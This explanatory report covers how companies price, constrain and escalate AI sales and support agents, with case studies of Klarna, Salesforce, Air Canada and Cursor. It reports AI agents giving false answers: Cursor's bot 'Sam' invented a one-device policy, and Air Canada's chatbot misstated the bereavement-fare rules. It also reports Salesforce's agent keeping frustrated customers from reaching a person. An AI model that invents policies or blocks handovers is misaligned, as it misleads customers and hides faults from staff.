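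11x replied that it had lost many of its earliest customers but that retention had since reached 79%, and its chief executive admitted that its processes for handling logos were poor. Both figures could be true, for different periods. The finance newsletter OnlyCFO suggested in *AI Company Accused of Fraud?* that careless record-keeping might explain much of what TechCrunch had found, and pointed out that early opt-outs are common in start-up contracts. But customers who leave after three months have usually decided that the product isn't worth the money, and that matters more to a buyer than how 11x counted the revenue from them.

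Most of the evidence that Alice works comes from 11x. The company reports that its customers see 30% more meetings per account executive and a 50% lower cost per lead, and describes these as averages, not a guarantee. It gives no sample size or comparison group with these figures. The MIT AI Agent Index, an academic catalogue, lists what Alice can do but cites 11x's website as its source. Tests of AI agents on customer-record tasks don't measure how well an agent persuades strangers to take a meeting.

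The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, sued Air AI in August 2025. According to its *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgments, and Other Relief* (2025), Air AI advertised "conversational AI" that could replace sales representatives, and sold it in packages with business coaching for $15,000 to $30,000. Licences to resell the technology cost up to $100,000. The FTC alleged that the software was "glitchy", that one promised tool never appeared, and that the company rarely honoured its refund guarantees. It estimated that customers paid roughly $19 million.

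The FTC announced a settlement with Air AI and its operators on 24 March 2026, according to the National Law Review's *Company Banned from Marketing Business Opportunities to Settle FTC Charges* (2026). The proposed order bans them from selling business opportunities and sets an $18 million judgment. Because they can't pay, the FTC agreed to suspend most of it and collect $50,000, about 0.25% of what customers had allegedly paid. The order needed a judge's approval to take effect.

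The case was mainly about promises of earnings and refunds, so it provides little evidence about the quality of Ava or Alice. It does show that a refund guarantee depends on the seller's ability to pay.

### What the price rewards

In late 2026, 11x's *Alice Pricing* listed the cheapest plan at $3,750 a month, billed annually, for up to 2,000 new prospects a month. That is $45,000 a year, or about $1.88 per prospect if the customer uses the full allowance. The same page gave the starting price as $36,000 a year, which would be $1.50 per prospect, so a buyer should get the figure in writing. 11x provides quotes for larger plans. It separately sells Julian, an agent that answers incoming enquiries, from $5,333 a month for 2,000 phone calls or $2,417 a month for 3,000 chats.

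11x compares Alice with a human SDR, who it says costs $8,000 to $12,000 a month in salary, benefits, tools and management. The comparison leaves out the staff time needed to write the knowledge base, read escalations and sample Alice's messages. 11x also advertises "no ramp time", but its instructions include warming up new mailboxes and starting below the target volume.

Alice's customers pay per prospect, regardless of how many messages each one receives. The cost of a meeting is therefore the price per prospect divided by the share of prospects who agree to meet. If a prospect costs $1.88 and 0.5% agree (an invented rate), each meeting costs about $375. If the rate halves, each meeting costs the customer twice as much, but 11x earns the same unless the customer decides not to renew.

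The arrangement gives customers a reason to choose prospects carefully, since each poor match uses up part of the allowance, but much less reason to stop writing to the people they have chosen. 11x tells buyers that adding channels or follow-ups doesn't increase the bill. If a company sent one more email to all 2,000 prospects and got two extra meetings, it would pay 11x nothing more, and the other 1,998 people would receive another unwanted email. The risk of spam complaints discourages this somewhat, and 11x itself recommends longer gaps and better research over frequent messages.

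Artisan sells credits that customers spend as Ava works. Writing messages, answering replies and contacting recycled prospects all use credits, so customers pay Artisan more when Ava keeps pursuing prospects. Customers also pay a small charge for each address they test to see whether it will bounce, though skipping the test can damage the sender's reputation.

Neither vendor's basic price depends on whether a meeting takes place or leads to a sale. Some customer support vendors charge for each case their agent resolves, and a sales vendor could charge for each meeting. It would then profit from booking people with little intention of buying, unless the account executive had to confirm that the meeting was worthwhile.

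## Fin and Agentforce: when an AI support agent hands over to a person

An AI support agent starts work when a customer writes in, so it doesn't choose whom to contact. Its owner's hardest decision is when it should pass the customer to an employee, which support teams call a handover or an escalation. The company pays for software that does little if the agent hands over too readily, but a customer with an urgent problem may get stuck talking to it if it hands over too rarely.

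Intercom, which makes customer service software, sells a ready-made support agent called Fin. Salesforce, best known for its CRM, sells Agentforce, a platform on which companies build their own agents for support and other work. Both products combine written instructions with ordinary program logic, but they divide the work between the two differently.

### Fin's guidance

Guidance is Intercom's name for short instructions in ordinary language. A company might use it to set Fin's tone, or to have Fin ask which phone a customer owns before suggesting a fix. Sher writes in *Fin Guidance best practices* that Fin's language model makes a "judgment call" on whether to follow each instruction. Sher recommends using capital letters in critical instructions, such as "NEVER apologize to customers". The capitals may help, but the rule is still an instruction that the model might not follow.

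Fin can't apply a rule such as "If you don't know the answer, escalate to a human", because it reads the owner's guidance before it searches the company's help articles for an answer.

Instructions can also contradict each other. In one of Sher's invented examples, one rule lets Fin offer a 15% credit to a customer with a billing error, while another sends every billing error to the billing team and forbids credits. Fin might follow either. A company can have up to 100 pieces of guidance active at once, probably written by several people over many months, so contradictions are easy to miss.

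Software enforces limits on which guidance the model gets. If the owner restricts an instruction to customers on the Pro plan, Fin never receives it in conversations with anyone else.

### Procedures

Sher advises against using guidance for refunds and other multi-step processes. Intercom has a separate feature for these, called Procedures. Intercom's *Fin Procedures explained* describes a Procedure as a document of plain-language steps that the owner can extend with if/else conditions, code and connections to other systems. For example, a step might tell Fin to ask for a photo of the damage, and a few lines of code might then check whether the customer bought the item within the last 30 days.

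The owner can write a condition in ordinary language or in Python code. Code is much more reliable, because a model has to interpret a phrase such as "if the customer bought the item recently", while code compares two dates. Intercom acknowledges in its troubleshooting advice that Fin can take the "else" path when it should have taken the "if" path, and suggests code for complicated logic.

Code doesn't make the whole Procedure predictable, however. The model usually selects a Procedure based on the customer's message, and Fin sometimes answers from a help article instead. Intercom also advertises that Fin can revisit or skip steps as a conversation changes. This helps when a customer gives her order number before Fin asks for it, but Fin can also skip a step that the owner considered essential. Intercom's troubleshooting advice covers this problem too.

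Owners can test a Procedure with Simulations, in which an AI model plays the customer and judges whether Fin met the owner's criteria. The tests help find steps that Fin skips, but they cover only the situations someone thought to include.

### Access to customer data

Fin reads and changes outside records through data connectors, which send requests to systems such as a shop's order database. In June 2026 Intercom began letting owners choose which fields in a system's reply Fin can read. If a shop hides a customer's date of birth, Fin can't read it and so can't reveal it, whatever the customer writes.

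The owner also has to make sure that Fin gives data to the right person. For a company's website, Intercom recommends a signed token that proves which customer has logged in. The token doesn't cover other channels, such as email, so Intercom recommends a one-time passcode or a similar check there. Intercom's *Email verification for Data Connectors with One-Time Passcode* (2025) announced that Fin can email the customer a code and run the data connector only after she enters it.

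Even a verified customer can type somebody else's order number. Fin might also invent a number that happens to belong to another customer, a risk that Intercom calls low but "not zero". Intercom recommends that the company's own server check that the order belongs to the person asking, but leaves the company to build this check.

If a connector request fails during a Procedure, Fin doesn't automatically retry it, and without instructions for this situation it may stop or make up a reply. It might tell a customer that her refund is on its way when the payment system never received the request. Testing connectors also carries a risk because the tests use real data, so testing a "delete" request deletes the actual record.

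### What makes Fin escalate

As of November 2026, Intercom's *Manage Fin AI Agent's escalation guidance and rules* describes three ways Fin can be made to escalate. Fin escalates by default in some situations, such as when a customer clearly asks for a person. It also follows Escalation Rules, which are conditions the owner builds from menus, and Escalation Guidance, which is text the model interprets.

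Intercom calls the rules "data-driven", which makes them sound equally dependable. But some of the data comes from Fin's own reading of the conversation:

| What the owner wants to catch | How Fin detects it | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| An order total above a set amount | Software compares a stored number | The rule hands over the conversation |
| A customer marked as a VIP | Software reads a stored value | The rule hands over the conversation |
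| A topic, such as a bug report | Fin labels the conversation, then software checks the label | The rule hands over the conversation if the label is right |
| A request for a person | Fin recognises the request | Fin usually hands over at once, but may offer a choice first |
| A mention of a competitor | The model interprets the owner's guidance | Fin hands over if it applies the guidance |

Only the rules in the first two rows work without a model's judgment. The rule for bug reports, like Alice's handling of replies, depends on the model choosing the right category. The first two rules still need a value to check, so the software can't apply a rule about order totals unless someone has stored the total in the conversation.

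When an escalation rule matches, Fin doesn't answer the question. It normally posts a short message and passes the conversation on. Escalation rules also work when another company's agent uses Fin only to answer single questions, although Intercom says Fin can't decide for itself to hand over in that mode.

Asking Fin for a person does not always lead straight to a handover. If a customer asks right after Fin introduces itself, Fin offers a handover and waits for the customer to accept. It does the same when a customer types only "agent" or repeats the same thing across three turns. Fin never makes the offer twice in a row, so if the same situation comes up again right after an offer, it hands over.

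Owners can write guidance that makes Fin less likely to escalate, but Intercom warns that Fin may not follow it when a customer clearly asks for a person. That lapse benefits customers, but it doesn't help them if the company has nobody to receive the conversation, because Fin then doesn't offer a handover at all.

A rule can also have Fin ask an employee for help without handing over the conversation. With the "Ask for input" option, Fin drafts a reply and holds it until an employee responds. But Fin asks only when its confidence falls below a threshold set by the owner, so a matching rule doesn't guarantee that a person sees the draft unless the threshold is at its highest level. The owner also chooses what happens if nobody responds in time. One option is for Fin to send its latest draft without an employee's approval and continue the conversation.

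### How Agentforce sorts a request

An Agentforce agent first classifies the customer's request. The agent's builder divides its job into categories. Salesforce called these categories "topics" until April 2026, when it renamed them "subagents", according to its *Agentforce Technical Release Readiness* (2026). A component called the Agent Router picks a category based on the customer's message and the conversation so far.

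In Salesforce's training material for support agents, each subagent has a classification description, which helps the router identify suitable requests, and a scope, which defines what the agent can do within that subagent. It also has instructions, and actions the agent can run, such as a search for an order.

Salesforce gives the example of an Order Management subagent with four actions. It can find an order by number, find one by email address, look up the status of a return and create a return label. Choosing this subagent focuses the model on those actions and their instructions.

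Dividing the agent into subagents limits the harm a routing mistake can do. If the router sends a complaint about a broken desk to a subagent for furniture care, the customer may get unhelpful advice about varnish, but that subagent can't change her order. The opposite mistake could give the agent access to actions it doesn't need, so builders should keep powerful actions in subagents with narrow descriptions.

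### What the agent's account can reach

An Agentforce agent that serves the public runs under its own user account, because members of the public have no employee account in the company's Salesforce system. An administrator gives the agent's account permissions much as they would for an employee. Some permissions control whether it can read, create, edit or delete a type of record, such as orders. Others can hide one field, such as a date of birth, or limit which individual records it can see.

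The agent's permissions are enforced, but they apply to the agent and not to the customer it is talking to. The agent uses one account for all customers, so if that account can read all orders, its permissions won't stop the agent from showing one customer's order to another. The action that finds the order therefore has to check who is asking. A company that uses Fin needs the same check on its own server.

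Many of an agent's actions run either a flow, a program that an administrator builds from visual blocks, or code in Apex, Salesforce's programming language. Developers can give either one wider access than the agent's account has, so an administrator who reviews only the account may underestimate what the agent can change. The safest arrangement is an account with limited access and actions that each do one small thing. A data leak that researchers demonstrated in Agentforce in 2025 gave companies a good reason to adopt this arrangement.

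### Why Salesforce added scripts

At first, builders controlled the order of an Agentforce agent's work mainly through written instructions. Salesforce's *A Practical Guide to Reliable AI Agents That Work* says that agents in the company's own early deployments didn't always behave as intended, even with detailed prompts.

Salesforce's guidance for software architects gives a more specific reason. The agents had no record of which required steps a customer had completed, so an agent could send her back to a step she had already finished. It also could not enforce the order of steps, such as checking her identity before looking up her account.

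Long processes make the problem worse. If an agent follows each instruction 90% of the time and its errors are independent, it completes a five-step refund correctly in about 59% of conversations (0.9⁵). Salesforce told the trade news site Salesforce Ben that 90% consistency "is not okay" in financial services or healthcare.

Salesforce responded with Agent Script, a language for writing agents, which it introduced in October 2025 (Salesforce, 2025). A builder can use it to combine instructions for the model with steps that the software carries out in a fixed order. For instance, the script can record whether a customer has proved her identity and block an action until she has. The version of Agentforce that includes Agent Script became generally available in February 2026.

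Kharrat, a director of product management at Salesforce, describes six levels of control, of which scripts are the strictest. At the first level, the model chooses among actions with no instructions. The second level adds instructions, the third adds company data to base answers on, and the fourth adds variables, which are stored values such as an order number. The fifth adds actions that run in a fixed way, and the sixth adds Agent Script. A spending limit written at the second level is an instructed limit, but a script can enforce the same limit.

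Salesforce presents this heavy use of scripts as temporary, predicting in an article about why models need them that agents will "graduate from following scripted controls" to more complex work. That may be true of conversation, where a script can be clumsy. It seems less likely for refund limits, because a company would still want a fixed limit even if the model were much better, just as it does with experienced staff.

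### A $340 refund

Suppose an online furniture shop lets its AI support agent refund up to $200. Mara's $340 desk arrives cracked, and she asks for her money back. The amounts and people are invented, but the shop could build the following refund process in either product.

| Stage | Fin | Agentforce |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise the request | The model starts the refund Procedure | The Agent Router picks the subagent for orders |
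| Find the order | Fin emails Mara a code, then a data connector fetches her order | The script checks her identity, then an action fetches her order |
| Check the limit | Code in the Procedure compares $340 with $200 | A condition in the script compares the same numbers |
| Stop the payment | The Procedure waits for an employee's decision | The script keeps the refund action unavailable and transfers the conversation |
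| Finish the case | Fin sends the refund if the employee approves it | The employee decides and replies to Mara |

Both designs stop the refund by comparing the amount with $200, and neither relies on a model to make that comparison. But a model has to recognise the request first. If Fin answers from a help article, or the Agent Router picks the wrong subagent, nobody considers Mara's refund, and the shop may lose her as a customer even though it has lost no money.

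Salesforce's example subagent has an even simpler limit, because none of its four actions pays a refund. The agent can create a return label for the desk but can't send Mara money. A company that doesn't want its agent to pay refunds can leave out that action.

With Fin, the shop could also use an Escalation Rule that sends customers with orders over $200 straight to an employee. The rule would hand Mara over even if she wanted only $15 back for a missing handle, because it checks the order total and not the refund amount.

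Some companies rely on guidance for the whole process. Torrez, in *[Fin Guidance] Refund and Return Conversations*, sets out a shop's instructions for Fin. Fin should collect the order number, photos and the reason for the return, then offer store credit, an exchange or a repair before mentioning a refund. It should pass threats of legal action and refund requests over a certain amount to a person. Because these rules are guidance, they all depend on the model following them, including the limit on refunds. If Fin has no connector that can pay refunds, a mistake would only result in a wrong promise, but the customer may expect the shop to honour it.

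The limit is most dependable in the payment system itself. Intercom lets Fin use some connectors directly, outside any Procedure. If the refund connector is one of them, Fin could pay Mara without running the code that checks the amount. A server that refuses any refund over $200 from the agent's account would prevent this, and would also block an excessive refund caused by a script error or a skipped step. In Salesforce, a validation rule, which rejects records that break a condition, can enforce the same limit on refund records.

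### What the employee receives

Fin's approval step is called "Loop in teammate / agent". According to Perrott's *Human in the Loop approvals for Fin Procedures*, the employee gets a card with a question the shop wrote in advance, such as "Can I refund this order?", and any data that earlier connectors fetched. For Mara's refund, the card could show the price, the delivery date and her previous returns. The employee fills in a form with fields such as "Approved" and "Reason". Intercom's *Procedures* (2026) adds that this person doesn't need to work in support, so a finance manager can approve a refund from Slack.

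Perrott explains that Fin can't use the employee's answer unless the builder adds another step to the Procedure to read it, followed by a condition that branches on the result. If the builder forgets this, an employee could click "no" without affecting what Fin does next. Testing a refusal as well as an approval would reveal the mistake.

The employee can also take over the conversation, which stops Fin. If nobody responds before the time limit, Fin sends Mara the shop's prewritten message and passes her to a team, a particular employee or another automated workflow. Fin doesn't pay the refund. When money is involved, this is much safer than the "Ask for input" setting that lets Fin carry on with its draft.

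Mara may have a long wait. Fin doesn't answer her new messages until the employee acts, and in Intercom's recommended set-up, the shop's usual alarms for slow replies are off during this time. The owner can also pause the time limit outside office hours, so with a two-hour limit, a request that arrives shortly before closing on Friday might not reach another employee until late Monday morning.

When Fin hands over the whole conversation, the employee needs to know why, and above all what Fin has already promised. Without a summary, they have to read the conversation to find out. When a developer uses Intercom's programming interface to start the handover, Fin adds a summary as an internal note by default, according to Intercom's *Escalate to a human*. In June 2026, Intercom's *Procedures availability and access* still listed an automatic summary for Procedures as missing and planned for "early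 2026".

Agentforce normally hands over through Omni-Channel, which Salesforce customers already use to assign work to support staff. The employee who accepts Mara's conversation can read the messages next to her customer record. The transcript doesn't necessarily show which condition in the script caused the transfer, so the shop should have the script save the reason and the refund amount.

Companies that use Fin with another vendor's help desk need to keep their own record of approvals. In this setup, Fin sends the question to the company's system and waits for a reply, which can come from a person or another program. Intercom's *Human in the Loop approvals for Fin Procedures* says these decisions can't be tracked in Intercom. To find out later who approved Mara's refund, or whether anybody did, the shop would have to check its own logs.

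### What counts as a resolution

Intercom charges for Fin by result. In November 2026, a resolution by chat or email cost $0.99 for companies using Intercom's own help desk. A resolution is confirmed when the customer says the answer helped, and assumed when the customer leaves after an answer without asking for more help.

The difference between a charge and no charge can be small, as Intercom's billing rules show:

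| How the conversation ends | Charge |
|---|---|
| The customer thanks Fin for its answer | $0.99 |
| The customer leaves after an answer | $0.99 |
| The customer leaves after Fin asks a clarifying question | None |
| The customer asks for a person and Fin hands over | None |
| The customer asks for a person, Fin asks for more details, and she leaves | $0.99 if Fin had already answered her |
| A general escalation rule hands over the conversation | None |
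| A Procedure reaches a handover that the owner planned | $0.99 |

If Mara gives up after a useless answer, the shop still pays. Intercom says so, and removes the charge if she returns to the same conversation for more help. It doesn't promise a refund if she phones the shop or complains on social media instead.

The fifth row is harder to defend. Intercom tells companies they won't pay when a customer explicitly asks for a person, but its rules make this exception for companies that have Fin collect information before a handover. Customers who want a person but get another question from Fin have good reason to leave, and Intercom counts it as a success if they do.

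Intercom's *Fin pricing* sets a 24-hour wait for companies that use Fin with another help desk. If the customer doesn't reply to Fin's last answer in that time, Intercom assumes that Fin resolved her problem. Phone calls cost more, at $1.99 per outcome, and the definition of a resolution is looser. Once Fin has given at least one answer, a call counts as resolved if the line drops "for any reason", unless the caller asked for a person or hung up during a transfer.

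How an employee takes over a case can also affect whether Intercom counts it as a resolution. If the employee takes over after an "Ask for input" request, Intercom reports an escalation and doesn't bill a resolution. If the employee takes over during a Procedure's approval step, Perrott lists the result as an assumed resolution, which Intercom normally bills. A shop that handles Mara's refund through an approval step should check its invoice, because it might pay $0.99 for a case its own employee finished.

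### Whether the price discourages handovers

Intercom argues that charging by result gives it the same interest as its customers in improving Fin, because it earns nothing from a failed answer. Intercom's *From resolutions to outcomes* (2026) reports an average resolution rate of 67% in March, up from previous months, and explains why the company would also start charging for planned handovers. Intercom says Fin can do valuable work without resolving a case, such as when it collects the facts of a billing dispute and passes them to an employee for a decision.

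The change removes one reason for Intercom to discourage handovers. Previously, Intercom would have earned nothing if the shop's Procedure sent Mara's refund to an employee. Now it earns $0.99, the same as for a resolution. However, the price of a handover now depends on where the owner writes the instruction. "Pass refunds over $200 to a person" is free as a general escalation rule but costs $0.99 as the planned end of a Procedure.

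Intercom earns nothing from unplanned handovers, and its advice discourages them. It warns that broad escalation guidance lowers the resolution rate, and that most customers accept a handover when Fin offers one, even if Fin could have solved the problem. It recommends using such offers sparingly. This could be sound advice about saving employees' time, but it also suits Intercom, which is paid per resolution. Intercom also warns against leaving vulnerable or angry customers with the agent.

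The buyer has a stronger financial reason to avoid handovers than Intercom does. Sacra's *Intercom monetizes AI per resolution*, an investor research report, puts the cost of a human resolution at roughly $10 to $15. On that estimate, a shop saves at least $9 each time Fin handles a case without a handover, about nine times what Intercom earns. A manager who has promised savings may therefore make it hard for customers to reach a person, whatever the vendor recommends.

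Complaints on Intercom's customer forum suggest that the billing rules can also affect how employees behave. In *Fin's flawed assumed resolved & pricing design*, a customer describes people spending many minutes with Fin before they click "Speak to Human" and he can step in. He says this leads to less satisfied customers, slower solutions, incorrect statistics and higher bills. Another user reports that Fin gets credit when an employee intervenes. In another thread, *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*, Intercom admits that it wrongly told customers at an event that they wouldn't pay if an employee replied after Fin. The charge still applies in that case unless the end customer asks for more help.

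These complaints show that the rules have annoyed some buyers and confused even Intercom's presenters. But neither they nor Intercom's 67% figure measures how many assumed resolutions were failures, because Intercom counts a customer's silence as a success. If Fin resolved 670 of a shop's 1,000 conversations, the bill would be $663.30. If 100 of those customers had left without help (an invented figure), each real resolution would have cost about $1.16. That is still cheap compared with an employee, so the higher price matters less than the 100 customers the shop wrongly believes it helped.

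A buyer can estimate how many assumed resolutions failed by checking whether a random sample of those customers wrote again, phoned, returned the product or cancelled. The buyer should do this before tightening the escalation rules, because fewer handovers will raise the resolution rate even if Fin's answers don't improve.

A spending cap, by contrast, can increase handovers. Intercom lets owners set a hard limit on Fin's usage, and once Fin reaches it, Fin may pass employees conversations it could have handled. A shop with a low cap could find its support team suddenly busy at the end of the month, even if customers' questions had not changed.

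Sacra says that two competitors, Sierra and Decagon, also charge per resolution, though Decagon has offered a price per conversation too. Salesforce launched Agentforce in 2024 at $2 per conversation and added a price of $0.10 per action in May 2025. With a price per conversation, nobody has to decide whether a customer's silence counts as a resolution, and the vendor is paid even when its agent hands over to a person. But the buyer takes on more of the risk, because it also pays for conversations in which the agent achieves nothing. With a price per action, an agent that looks up the same order three times costs more than one that finds it on the first attempt.

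## AI support staff in use: Klarna, Salesforce, Air Canada and Cursor

Klarna and Salesforce have published figures on how much work is left for people once an AI agent is answering customers, and both have since changed how they divide the work between AI and staff. Air Canada and Cursor each had to deal with customers who had received a false answer from their AI.

### Klarna's 700 agents

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay later, launched a support assistant built on OpenAI's models in early 2024. After a month, it announced that the assistant had held 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of its customer service chats, and was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. According to the announcement, which appears in FF News' *Klarna AI assistant handles two-thirds of customer service chats*, customers were as satisfied as with human agents and finished in under 2 minutes instead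 of 11, and repeat inquiries fell by 25%.

Klarna produced all these numbers itself. OpenAI also published them, but that isn't independent confirmation, because OpenAI supplied the model and was repeating Klarna's figures.

The 700 is an estimate of workload, not a count of people who lost their jobs. A rough check suggests it isn't wildly inflated. Split among 700 people, 2.3 million conversations is about 3,300 each. At 11 minutes per conversation, those would take about 600 hours, almost four times a full-time month, so each person would have had to handle about four chats at once, which is possible in text support. But the assistant probably got the easier questions, which people would also have answered faster than average. If so, fewer than 700 people could have done the work.

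The drop in repeat inquiries is more informative than the satisfaction score, since customers who get a wrong answer often come back. But some of the drop could come from customers who gave up.

Klarna's total workforce fell from about 5,000 to 3,500 by mid-2024, largely because the company didn't replace people who left, according to *Klarna AI Customer Service* (2026), a case study by the software vendor Perspective AI. Fortune (2024) reported in December that chief executive Sebastian Siemiatkowski had presented the company's results through an AI-generated version of himself to prove that AI could ultimately replace all jobs. Five months later, he told Bloomberg that Klarna had cut too deeply and was hiring people for support again. He said the company had given too much weight to cost, which lowered quality. If so, the satisfaction score Klarna advertised in 2024 either changed later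 or never reflected the lower quality.

Klarna's new human agents have a different job from the old ones. Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support* describes a plan in which AI handles the easy questions and people provide a "VIP" service. Klarna has been recruiting some of these agents from its own customers, who log in when needed, much like Uber drivers.

The assistant kept its workload when human agents returned. On the third-quarter 2025 earnings call, Siemiatkowski said it was doing the work of 853 agents and had saved $60 million, CX Dive reported. Sacra gives "more than 850" for early 2026. These are again Klarna's own figures, and 853 is only 22% more than the company claimed after the first month.

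### Salesforce's own help site

Salesforce began using Agentforce on its help site in October 2024. At first it offered the agent in English to about a tenth of the site's traffic, and only to logged-in customers. Bernard Slowey, who led the project, told VentureBeat that the first week brought 126 conversations, so his team could read every one. By July 2025 there were about 45,000 a week.

Salesforce has its support agent pass some questions to people. *Lessons from 500,000 Agentforce Customer Conversations* says the company told the agent to hand over anything about renewing a contract. When a customer reports an outage, the agent apologizes and passes the report to an engineer, according to Salesforce's *2 Million Conversations Handled by Agentforce, and We're Just Getting Started*.

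The share of conversations that Salesforce counts as resolved has varied considerably. Semjonova reports in *What Is Coming Next for Salesforce's Infamous Help Portal?* that in March 2026 Slowey wanted to reach 80% by the end of the year. A higher figure followed within months, but CX Today's *Why Salesforce Agentforce Contact Center Just Changed the Automation Scorecard* notes that it has no stated time period or independent audit. Salesforce or its executives supplied every number in this table.

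| Date | Conversations so far | Resolved | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 500,000 | 84% | Salesforce |
| July 2025 | 1 million | 84% | VentureBeat |
| Late 2025 | 2.6 million | 63% | Salesforce |
| March 2026 | 3.3 million | 62% | Semjonova |
| Mid-2026 | 4.3 million | 70% | CX Today |
| After mid-2026 | Over 5 million | More than 63% | Salesforce |

The fall from 84% to 63% doesn't necessarily mean that the agent got worse, because Salesforce was changing how it counted resolutions. Slowey explained in mid-2025 that the company now relied on a survey at the end of the conversation asking whether the agent had solved the problem (reported by Semjonova in *Has Agentforce Moved from Hype to Reality?*). A later Salesforce guide instead defines a resolution as any interaction that ends without a handover, and counts customer-confirmed resolutions separately. Like Intercom's assumed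 resolutions, this definition counts a customer who leaves after a useless answer as a success.

The agent may also have faced harder questions as more people used it. Paul O'Sullivan, a Salesforce executive, said its accuracy dropped after general release. Semjonova reports in *Salesforce Made These Mistakes With Agentforce So You Don't Have To* that he had seen customers' agents score between the high 80s and 90% in tests, then 50% to 60% with real users.

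### What a low handover rate can hide

In the early months, the Salesforce agent passed only 1% of conversations to a person. "We were literally high fiving each other," Slowey told VentureBeat. Then his team read the conversations and found frustrated customers asking for a person while the agent kept trying to help. Salesforce made it easier to reach a person, and the handoff rate rose to about 5%.

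A conversation can end with the customer's problem solved, with a handover, or with the customer giving up. If *s*, *h* and *g* are the shares of conversations that end in each way, then

*s* + *h* + *g* = 1.

A company can measure *h* exactly because its software carries out the handovers. But if *h* is 1%, the company knows only that *s* and *g* add up to 99%, not how much each contributes. One company with this handover rate might have solved the problems of 95% of its customers and lost 4%, while another might have solved 60% and lost 39%. In April 2025 Salesforce reported that 84% of conversations ended in a resolution and 4% in a handover, which leaves 12% that ended in neither.

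A survey helps separate *s* from *g*, but people who gave up are probably less likely to fill it in. Suppose the agent helps 600 customers and fails 300 (invented numbers). If half of those it helped and a tenth of those it failed answer the survey, the company gets 300 yeses and 30 noes. It would report a 91% success rate when the real rate was 67%.

Comparing satisfaction scores has a similar weakness. Salesforce says its agent and its employees score about the same, but the employees get the problems the agent couldn't solve, from customers who may already be annoyed. Equal scores could mean the employees are doing much better work.

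Reading the conversations, as Slowey's team did, is slower but less likely to mislead. Salesforce has also started keeping separate counts of customers who ask for a person straight away and those who ask after the agent has failed. Only the second count is much use for judging the quality of the agent's answers.

Salesforce made a related mistake when it removed search from its help site on 29 September 2025, leaving customers to ask Agentforce. It did so because only 1.7% of sessions used search, but those sessions came from some of the site's heaviest users, who complained loudly. Semjonova (2025) reports in *Search Is Back on Salesforce Help Nearly 2 Months After Community Backlash* that search returned on 14 November and that Slowey admitted he had made the decision "too soon". He also set up a council of users to comment on changes before they happen.

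### Fewer cases and far fewer staff

Marc Benioff, Salesforce's chief executive, said in a 2025 interview that he had cut the support staff "from 9,000 heads to about 5,000" because he needed fewer of them. *Salesforce confirms 4,000 job cuts as AI takes over customer support*, published by Computing, quotes him saying that AI now handled about half of customer conversations. *Salesforce CEO Pressed on Cutting 4,000 Customer Support Reps* (Mitchell, 2025) reports that the agents had handled 1.5 million queries and people roughly the same number.

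Salesforce's other figures don't support the conclusion that the agent took over half of the employees' work. In mid-2025 the company said its support team was getting 5% fewer cases than a year before, a drop of 27,000. That implies a starting point of 540,000 cases, or about three months' worth at the two million requests a year that Salesforce reports. In three months the agent was having about 390,000 conversations and resolving 84% of them, or about 328,000. The support team therefore got one fewer case for roughly every 12 conversations that Salesforce counted as resolved.

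Most of the other 11 customers would presumably have found a help article on their own or not bothered to ask. The agent may have saved them time, but it didn't reduce employees' work. A 5% drop in cases can't by itself explain a 44% cut in staff. Perhaps each employee now handles more cases, or Salesforce wanted a smaller department anyway.

Salesforce later described the cuts in gentler terms, saying that the support team had shrunk "through attrition and redeployment". Salesforce (2026) reports that hundreds of support engineers moved to other parts of the company and that it left other positions unfilled. If that account is complete, most of the 4,000 jobs went because people left and were not replaced.

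### Air Canada's bereavement fares

Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about bereavement fares on 11 November 2022, the day Moffatt's grandmother died. The chatbot answered that people who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of getting their ticket, but it linked to a page that contradicted this. Moffatt bought a ticket to Toronto and later one back, and applied for the reduced fare on 17 November. In February 2023 an Air Canada employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline still didn't pay the difference.

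Moffatt took the claim to the Civil Resolution Tribunal in British Columbia, which handles small claims. Rivers (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. To prove this, a customer has to show that:

1. The company owed the customer a duty of care.
2. It said something untrue or misleading.
3. It did so negligently.
4. The customer reasonably relied on the statement.
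5. The customer lost money as a result.

Air Canada argued that Moffatt could have found the right answer on the linked page. Rivers replied that customers have no reason to check one part of a company's website against another, and that Air Canada hadn't explained why the page deserved more trust than the chatbot. He ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. Rivers wrote that this amounted to treating the chatbot as "a separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". In his view, the chatbot was simply part of the website, and Air Canada was responsible for everything on it. The phrase "a separate legal entity" is Rivers's own, though some reports quote it as Air Canada's.

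The decision has less authority than its fame suggests. Business Law Today notes that it didn't come from a court. Air Canada also relied on its contract terms without filing a copy, so Rivers never had to decide whether such terms could protect a company.

Air Canada's chatbot probably chose from answers written in advance, as most support chatbots did in November 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. The airline didn't tell the tribunal how it worked. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, sees the ruling as an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. Rivers's main point should apply equally to a language model, since he said it makes no difference whether the information comes from a static page or a chatbot.

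Negligence might be harder to judge when a language model writes the answers, because a company can't review everything the model might say, as it could with prewritten answers. The company could argue that it took reasonable care by testing its agent thoroughly. A customer could respond that unpredictable answers call for more care, such as having a person approve promises about money.

### Cursor's invented login rule

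In April 2025 some customers of Cursor, an AI programming tool, found that switching between devices logged them out. One wrote to support and got an email from "Sam", an AI agent, saying that Cursor was "designed to work with one device per subscription as a core security feature". Cursor had no such policy, and the agent had made it up. eWeek quotes the email from a Reddit post that has since disappeared.

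The story spread among programmers, and Fortune mentions reports of cancelled subscriptions and complaints that Cursor hadn't been open about using AI. Michael Truell, a Cursor co-founder, wrote on Reddit that there was no such policy and that the answer had come from an AI support bot. He said Cursor had recently changed the security of its login sessions and was investigating whether this had caused the logouts. He also apologised on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, and said Cursor now labelled AI replies to support emails.

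The customer had reported what looked like a fault, and Sam said it was a rule. That answer annoyed people, and it also meant an engineer might never have heard about the problem. A new human employee could have made the same guess, but would more likely have asked somebody.

Restricting Sam's access to data wouldn't have helped, because the mistake required only permission to reply. Cursor could have had a person approve each draft, which is an enforced limit but slow. It could also have told Sam to refer any question its documentation didn't answer to a person, but that would have depended on Sam recognizing when an answer was missing. Labels on AI replies warn customers to be cautious but don't make the answers more accurate, and on Rivers's reasoning a customer may still be entitled to rely on those answers.

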